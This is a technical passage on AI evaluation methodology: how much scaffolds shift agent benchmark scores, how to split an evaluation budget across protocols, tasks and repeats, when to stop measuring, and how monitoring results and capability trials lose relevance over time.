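How much scores differ between scaffolds depends heavily on how bad the worst one is. Scores dropped most when a scaffold left out something the model needed, such as its earlier reasoning on ARC-AGI-3 or tools suited to code on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. METR compared only reasonably good scaffolds. Its result suggests that a careful evaluator would gain little by switching to a commercial tool, but it doesn't show that careless scaffolding is harmless.

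Scaffolds also use up budgets at different rates. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the minimal scaffold often reached a plausible repair and then ran out of its 50 steps, so a larger limit might remove part of its deficit. This effect overlaps with the gains McFadyen and colleagues measured from larger token budgets, so adding the two effects together would count some of the error twice.

Training can explain why a scaffold suits one model and not another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a finding that models fine-tuned on examples from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while base models varied far less. But a developer's own scaffold isn't always the best for its model. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 model-scaffold combinations on three benchmarks. Claude Code was Claude's best scaffold on two of them, and Codex never gave GPT its highest score. On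 Terminal-Bench, Claude beat GPT in OpenHands but lost by up to 30 points in the other three scaffolds that could run both models.

The same results can look stable or unstable across scaffolds depending on the scoring rule. On *Harness-Bench* (2026), which has 274 general tasks, the average score of a model listed as GPT Sol had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across seven scaffolds, but the share of tasks on which it earned full credit varied by 9.1 points.

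The most widely quoted figures are usually the largest. The 28-point gap on GAIA is the biggest Starace found at any level, however the errors are treated. With all runs included, the median of the ten gaps is about 11 points, and some of that is chance. Overall rankings can also be steadier than the reversals suggest. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga (2026) of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the order of the agents stable.

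### How much scaffold uncertainty to allow for

An evaluator can use these experiments to estimate roughly how much the scaffold contributes to τ, the elicitation uncertainty. The evaluator treats the scaffolds in an experiment as a random sample of those they might have used, and calculates how much one model's score varies across them. The same calculation separates variation shared by all models from variation specific to each model. The table gives standard deviations where the data allow it.

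| Tasks and scaffolds | Variation in one model's score | Part specific to each model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, three versions of one team's scaffold (Zhang and colleagues) | About 5 points | About 2 points |
| General-assistant questions, GAIA Level 2 (Starace) | 7 to 11 points | 6 to 9 points |
| Long software tasks, well-chosen scaffolds (METR) | No effect detected, but a factor of 2 in time horizon is possible | Unknown |
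| Command-line tasks, scaffolds from different developers (*Finding the Right Fit*) | Not comparable | Enough to turn a lead into a 30-point deficit in the extreme case |
| Long games that depend on memory (ARC Prize) | A difference of at least 36 points between two harnesses | Unknown |

The ranges for GAIA reflect the two ways of treating the spoiled runs. The first two rows are each based on only three scaffolds, so the true values could easily be half or twice as large. The table omits the scientific tasks. The scaffold's share of the variance was small there, but the researchers tried only two simple scaffolds.

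The middle column is the relevant one for a decision about one model. With 100 tasks, the standard error is at most 5 points, so scaffold uncertainty is about as large as sampling error in the coding experiment and clearly larger on GAIA. On tasks that depend on memory, evaluators should not treat a low score as evidence of low capability unless they have checked what the scaffold discards.

The last column matters more for comparing models. It also gives ρ, the correlation between two models' elicitation errors used in the earlier cancellation formula. Leaving aside other sources of elicitation error, ρ is the share of scaffold variance that is common to all models. It is roughly 0.85 to 0.9 in the coding experiment and 0.2 to 0.5 on GAIA Level 2, depending on the exact method and the treatment of the spoiled runs. A buyer comparing coding models in a single scaffold like those in the coding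 experiment can therefore expect most of the error to cancel, and would learn more from adding tasks than from fitting a scaffold to each model. On GAIA-like questions, a buyer who already has 100 tasks would learn more from trying each model in a scaffold that suits it.

These values describe the spread among scaffolds already tried, and a better one may exist. A regulator who needs an upper bound can't just add two standard deviations, because the largest improvements may come from fixing a fault nobody has noticed. For example, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings.

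## How to divide an evaluation budget and when to stop measuring

An evaluator with a fixed budget can buy more tasks, more protocols or more repeated runs, or can stop and keep the money. The right choice depends on prices and the sizes of the errors.

### What agent evaluations cost

For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 per attempt at a task. Ndzomga (2026) notes in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that this covered at most two scaffolds per benchmark and only one run of each combination of model and scaffold. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that eight runs of each combination would have cost about $320,000.

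The average hides large differences. The next table gives Ndzomga's figures for putting one agent through a whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (coding) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

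The $2,829 leaves out the caching discount, which providers give for text they have already processed. This discount can be large. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the cost of one coding run as $41.76, compared with the published figure of $489.29. An evaluator who planned with the published figure would have bought less than a tenth of the runs they could afford.

Spending more on a run doesn't necessarily elicit more of a model's capability. Hugging Face compares two agents on GAIA, one that scored 28.5% for $2,828 and another that scored 57.6% for $1,686. Trying many scaffolds also gets expensive. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), a study of scaffolds for models that control robots, spent over $120,000 on model calls for over 55,000 task runs, not counting the cost of the computers that ran the simulations.

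### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Evaluators can greatly shorten ordinary question-and-answer tests. Hugging Face cites a finding by Perlitz and colleagues that HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, gave nearly the same ranking of models with 100 to 200 times less computing. Another group cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. This works because a small subset of a test's thousands of questions often accounts for most of the differences between models.

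For agents, Hugging Face puts the possible saving at only 2 to 3.5 times, based on Ndzomga's method of keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. If a share p of agents solve a task, the information it provides about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a task that half of them solve and 0.09 for one that a tenth solve. In Ndzomga's own results, the method removed 44% to 70% of tasks, a slightly smaller saving of about 1.8 to 3.3 times.

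Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to cut because most start with only dozens or hundreds. Each remaining task still requires a long run, and results vary randomly between runs. The shortened test also has to work for scaffolds that didn't exist when the evaluator chose the tasks.

The shortened tests preserve rankings much better than scores. When Ndzomga chose tasks using results from some scaffolds and tested them on agents using another, the best selection methods still ordered about 90% of agent pairs correctly. But they predicted 65% of the variance in full scores, down from 90% when the test agents could share scaffolds with the earlier ones. The shortened tests therefore suit buyers comparing agents better than regulators applying fixed score thresholds.

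The method also needs results from earlier runs. Ndzomga recommends running five to ten agents on the full benchmark first, and again after a large jump in capability, since tasks of medium difficulty may have become easy. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, only 4 of the 65 tasks were of medium difficulty, too few for the method to work.

### Dividing 400 runs

Suppose an evaluator runs k protocols on the same n tasks, r times each, and averages all the results. If the protocols and tasks are random samples of those the evaluator might have used, the variance of the average is

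σP²/k + σT²/n + σPT²/(kn) + σe²/(knr)

where σP is the standard deviation between protocols, σT is the standard deviation between tasks, σPT measures how much a protocol's effect varies from task to task, and σe is the variation between repeated runs. Messing uses a longer version with further terms for judge models and temperature.

Adding tasks can't make up for having too few protocols, because n doesn't appear under σP² in the formula. In an invented example, σP is 12 points, σT is 40 and σe is 30, with no interaction between protocols and tasks. The evaluator has a budget of 400 runs.

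| Design | Variance from protocols | Variance from tasks | Variance from runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 protocol, 400 tasks | 144 | 4 | 2.25 | 12.3 |
| 1 protocol, 100 tasks, 4 repeats | 144 | 16 | 2.25 | 12.7 |
| 4 protocols, 100 tasks | 36 | 16 | 2.25 | 7.4 |
| 6 protocols, about 67 tasks | 24 | 24 | 2.25 | 7.1 |
| 16 protocols, 25 tasks | 9 | 64 | 2.25 | 8.7 |

With one protocol, even unlimited tasks would leave a standard deviation of 12 points. Four protocols bring it down to 7.4 with the same number of runs. With 16 protocols, the evaluator has too few tasks left and the error rises again. For a total of N runs without repeats, the best number of protocols is

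k = √N × σP/σT

which is 6 in the example. If σP were 5 points, roughly what scaffolds contributed in the coding experiment described earlier, it would be 2 or 3.

This assumes that a new protocol costs nothing to set up. If setting one up costs as much as 50 runs, the same budget is best spent on three protocols with 83 tasks each, which gives a standard deviation of 8.4. A different prompt costs much less than that, but a new scaffold may take an engineer weeks.

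When new tasks are available, adding them is better than repeating old ones, because a new task reduces the variance from tasks as well as the variance from runs. On a coding benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated results on the same task. At those values, unlimited repeats would remove only 5% to 41% of the variance in a model's average score. But an evaluator needs some repeats to estimate σe. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies tests that a language model scores, uses three runs for this reason.

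If tasks are plentiful, the evaluator can also give each protocol its own set of tasks. Four protocols with 100 different tasks each would give a standard deviation of 6.5 instead of 7.4. But using the same tasks for all four is better for comparing the protocols, just as it is for comparing models.

### Estimating the variances first

The best way to divide the budget depends on how much variance each source contributes, which differs greatly between tests, so Messing recommends a small pilot with the protocols that might realistically vary. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which language models judge the answers, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, which needs no judge, the questions accounted for about 80% and prompts for 2.7%. An evaluator should therefore add judges on AILuminate and questions on MMLU.

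For AILuminate, Messing estimates that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The largest design would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only about another 5%. *Ask Which, Not How Good* similarly argues that the error from judges favouring particular systems can be reduced only by adding judges, not questions.

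A pilot with few protocols gives only a rough estimate of σP, however many tasks it has. If scores under four protocols have a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95% interval for the true σP runs from about 7 to 45, even if tasks and runs add no error. The evaluator can use such a pilot to spot a very large source of error, but not to calculate an exact budget split.

### The best protocol or the average one

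The variance formula describes the error in an average over protocols, but a capability claim is about the best protocol available to the relevant user. Averaging four protocols gives a more precise estimate of the mean score, not of the best one. If protocol scores are normally distributed with a σP of 12, the best of four is on average 12.4 points above the mean of all protocols. Reporting the average would reintroduce the elicitation gap that the extra protocols had revealed.

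The average is still the right target for some decisions. A company that must use whatever scaffold its software supplier provides may want to know how the model performs under a typical one. For a safety decision, the evaluator should instead search the protocols for a strong one and then measure the model under it. The next table compares three ways to do this with the same 400 runs.

| Design | Expected advantage of the chosen protocol over the average one | Standard error of its score |
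|---|---|---|
| 1 protocol on 400 tasks | 0 points | 2.5 |
| 4 protocols on 100 tasks, keep the best | 12.0 points | About 5 |
| 16 protocols on 10 tasks, then the best on 240 new tasks | 16.6 points | 3.2 |

The third design is better than the second on both counts. Ten tasks are too few to measure any protocol accurately, but they are enough to discard most of the bad ones. Testing the winner on new tasks also avoids the selection inflation described earlier. That inflation would be under 1 point with four protocols on 100 tasks, but nearly 5 points with 16 protocols on 25 tasks.

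A large σP therefore makes an average harder to estimate, but it gives an evaluator who is estimating capability a reason to keep searching for better protocols. If σP were 2 points, even the best of 16 protocols would score only about 3.5 points above the average, and the evaluator might as well pick one protocol and add tasks.

The evaluator also has to decide how many protocols the relevant user would try. With a σP of 12, someone who tries three can expect their best score to be about 10 points above the average, and someone who tries 50 can expect about 27. The second figure depends heavily on the assumed bell curve, and in practice trying more protocols may stop producing improvements much sooner.

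### A stopping test

An evaluator can stop when no plausible answer would change the decision, even if the range of plausible answers is wide.

1. List the available actions and the date by which someone has to choose.
2. Find the range of capability over which each action is best, given the costs of the possible mistakes.
3. Estimate the capability, with a range that includes elicitation uncertainty as well as sampling error.
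4. If the range lies within one action's territory, stop and take that action.
5. If it crosses a boundary, find the measurement that would reduce the relevant uncertainty most cheaply. Buy it if the value of information, calculated as before, exceeds the cost and the result will arrive in time.
6. If no measurement meets those conditions, stop and choose with the information available.

The list of actions has to come from the people who make the decision. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose writing a "Context Brief" before choosing any test. It records the decision points, such as whether to go ahead with a pilot, and the evidence each one needs. In their example, a rail operator is considering an AI tool for screening job applicants. One question is whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework,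 which no benchmark score would answer.

Suppose a regulator would allow general release of a model with a capability below 40, restrict access between 40 and 60, and block release above 60. An evaluator runs 400 tasks under one protocol and gets a score of 55. If the average protocol is the right target, the usual 95% interval runs from 50 to 60, which is within the range for restricted access. Including the variation between protocols from the earlier example widens the interval to 31 to 79, which crosses both boundaries. If the same score had come from running four protocols on 100 tasks, the interval would run from 41 to 69. That would rule out general release, and any further work should concentrate on whether the capability exceeds 60.

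Uncertainty about which side of a boundary a model falls on doesn't by itself justify more measurement. If the loss from a wrong decision grows with the model's distance from the boundary, giving restricted access to a model just above 60 causes little more loss than blocking it. The evaluator might then spend a lot to find out which side of 60 the model is on and avoid almost no loss.

An evaluator who checks results repeatedly and stops as soon as a 95% interval lies entirely on one side of a boundary will be wrong more often than the 95% suggests. If they recalculate the interval after each of five equal batches of tasks, the chance that at least one of the intervals misses the true value is about 14%. To correct for this, they can fix the number of checks in advance and use a wider interval at each.

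### Choosing models when their quality is uncertain

*Which LLM for Which Work?* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents an exact test for when to stop measuring, for a company that has to assign one model to each kind of work within a fixed budget. The company knows the prices and the amount of each kind of work, but only a range for how well each model performs. The following numbers are invented.

| Model | Quality on coding | Quality on customer support | Price per request |
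|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80% | 85% | 3 cents |
| Small | 60% | 82% | 1 cent |

If the two kinds of work are equally common and the company can spend 2 cents per request on average, it can afford Large for only one of them. The best choice is Large for coding and Small for support, which gives an average quality of 81%, compared with 72.5% for the reverse.

To test this choice, the company lowers the quality figures for the two chosen pairs to the bottom of their ranges, raises all the others to the top, and solves the problem again. If every figure could be wrong by 3 points, the chosen assignment falls to 78% and the reverse rises to 75.5%. The choice is still best, so the company can stop measuring. If every figure could be wrong by 5 points, the chosen assignment falls to 76% and the reverse rises to 77.5%, so the decision isn't settled.

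One adverse case is enough because the same case is the worst for the chosen assignment whichever alternative within the budget it is compared with. Khosravi and Huo also prove that an error favouring one model can change the choice, but an error shared by all models on one kind of work never does, because it cancels out. The same cancellation makes rough comparisons between models possible.

When the test fails, only the model-and-work pairs on which the two solutions differ can settle the disagreement. To decide what to measure next, the company calculates how much total quality would fall if each rejected model were assigned to each kind of work in turn and the rest were reassigned as well as possible. The substitution with the smallest loss is the closest competitor. The company then runs either the competitor or the current choice on a random sample of that work, if it hasn't already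 done so, and repeats the test.

The random sample corrects a bias in the company's records, where a cheap model may look good because it received the easier requests. It doesn't narrow the ranges, because in this method they represent the difference between the recorded score and the outcome the company cares about, and more requests scored the same way would contain the same error.

Khosravi and Huo tried the test on LLMRouterBench, a dataset of many models' scores on the same prompts. With ranges 2 points wide, the test settled 21 of 30 cases under the tightest budget but none under a budget eight times the minimum possible spending, because a larger budget makes more rival assignments affordable. To estimate a realistic width, they used a log of video recommendations, treating clicks as the recorded score and likes as the real outcome, and found a median of 12.8 points. With ranges that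 wide, the test settled only 1 of 210 combinations of case and budget.

The width comes from a different kind of data, but it may not be too pessimistic, since the same calculation gave 33.6 points when a language model's judgments of chatbot answers were compared with human votes. A stronger objection is that an assignment passes the test only if it is best in every possible case, including one in which all the errors work against it. Requiring each model's error to be the same on all kinds of work settled only one more of the 420 combinations on two benchmarks. Still, a company could fail the test and have little to lose on average, because the test doesn't account for how likely the adverse case is.

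The paper also estimates the value of better information in dollars, using 150 management tasks from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs with real payouts. If a model fails, a person has to do the task for the full payout. Using the best single model for every task costs $71,625. Choosing among four models by their observed success rates in each price band costs $70,625, a saving of $1,000. Someone who knew in advance which models would succeed on each task would pay $35,625, saving a further $35,000.

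The $35,000 is the most an evaluation could save, because it assumes every outcome is predicted exactly, which no test could do. A company with these 150 tasks can turn down any proposal that costs more than $35,000 to improve on the success rates. It can't conclude that a $10,000 evaluation would be worthwhile, since nobody has shown how much of the $35,000 a real evaluation would save.

### When findings arrive faster than changes

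A result can cross a boundary and still be useless if nobody can act on it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), an October working paper, studies an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one a fortnight. Over the same period, the firm changed the agent's behaviour in production three times. This was monitoring of ordinary use rather than a capability evaluation, but the question of timing is the same.

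Zhang and Esposito prove that an evaluation has no value if its results can't change the repair schedule, which applies the earlier value-of-information result to a system in use. They conclude that a firm can't judge its evaluation budget separately from its repair budget. After the first change, on 12 April, the estimated rate of critical failures rose to a peak of 6.3% in May. The next production change wasn't made until 16 July, and by August the rate had fallen to 2.5%.

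The pattern suggests that repairs were scarcer than information, though Zhang and Esposito note that bundling many repairs into a few releases would produce the same pattern. The firm didn't record which finding led to which repair, so Zhang and Esposito can't say how much the evaluations improved the agent. The reviewers did detect a serious decline in a test version that never reached applicants.

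The study also estimates how long a result stays useful. The agent's measured reliability shifted even between recorded changes, possibly because of unlogged settings, silent updates by the model's provider or a different mix of applicants. After about five weeks, the accumulated uncertainty was as large as the effect of the biggest production change. This estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 1 to 21 weeks. Of the nine batches between the April and July changes, six were more than five weeks old by the July change.

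For a system that drifts, Zhang and Esposito give an approximate formula for the best time between evaluations:

h = √(2c/(κq))

where c is the cost of one round, q is the variance that drift adds each week, and κ is the weekly loss per unit of squared error in the firm's estimate. The formula applies when sampling error is small compared with the drift. If a round costs four times as much, the firm should wait twice as long between rounds. They didn't calculate h for micro1 because they knew neither c nor κ.

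The whole programme's cost can be compared with one possible benefit, a reduction in complaints about interviews. The reviewers' pay averaged $7,806 a month. In September, applicants filed about 428 fewer of these complaints than they would have if complaints had kept pace with technical-issue tickets since May. If handling each complaint costs $100, the programme pays for itself if it caused at least 18% of that reduction. At $25 a complaint, the threshold is 73%. These figures exclude the engineers' time, and the 428 depends heavily on the months chosen. The reduction would be much larger with June as the baseline.

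More scores would also have misled the firm if it hadn't checked which reviewer gave them. A reviewer who joined in May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the existing reviewer did. The raw scores therefore showed almost no trend, while the scores adjusted for this difference rose by about 0.1 standard deviations a month.

### Results that age before anyone uses them

Capability evaluations can become outdated even when the tested model never changes, because newer models replace it. A randomised trial published in 2026, with 153 participants, tested whether AI models from mid-2025 help biology novices with laboratory work. Such a trial comes much closer to real use than a benchmark does, but it takes laboratory space, supervision and months of work, and developers keep releasing models in the meantime. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon on software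 tasks grows about sevenfold in a year. Help with laboratory work may improve faster or more slowly.

How quickly such a trial becomes outdated depends on its result. If it showed that the models of mid-2025 helped novices, it would still be relevant to a regulator assessing later models, which are unlikely to be less capable. A finding that the mid-2025 models gave little help would be much weaker support for clearing a model released a year later.

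A larger trial would be more precise but might take longer. If a trial splits 153 people into two roughly equal groups and about half of them succeed, it can reliably detect a difference of about 23 percentage points or more. Halving that minimum would take about 600 people. If recruiting and supervising them delays the result by another six months, a regulator gets a more precise result about models that fewer people still use.

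An evaluator can make such a trial useful for longer by giving the same models a cheap benchmark of laboratory knowledge at the same time. If later models score about the same on the benchmark, the trial is still a reasonable guide to them. If they score much higher, a regulator knows that the old result no longer supports clearing a model, but not how much more the newer models would help. The organisers could also keep the laboratory, instructions and scoring rules ready, so that repeating the trial with current models takes less time.
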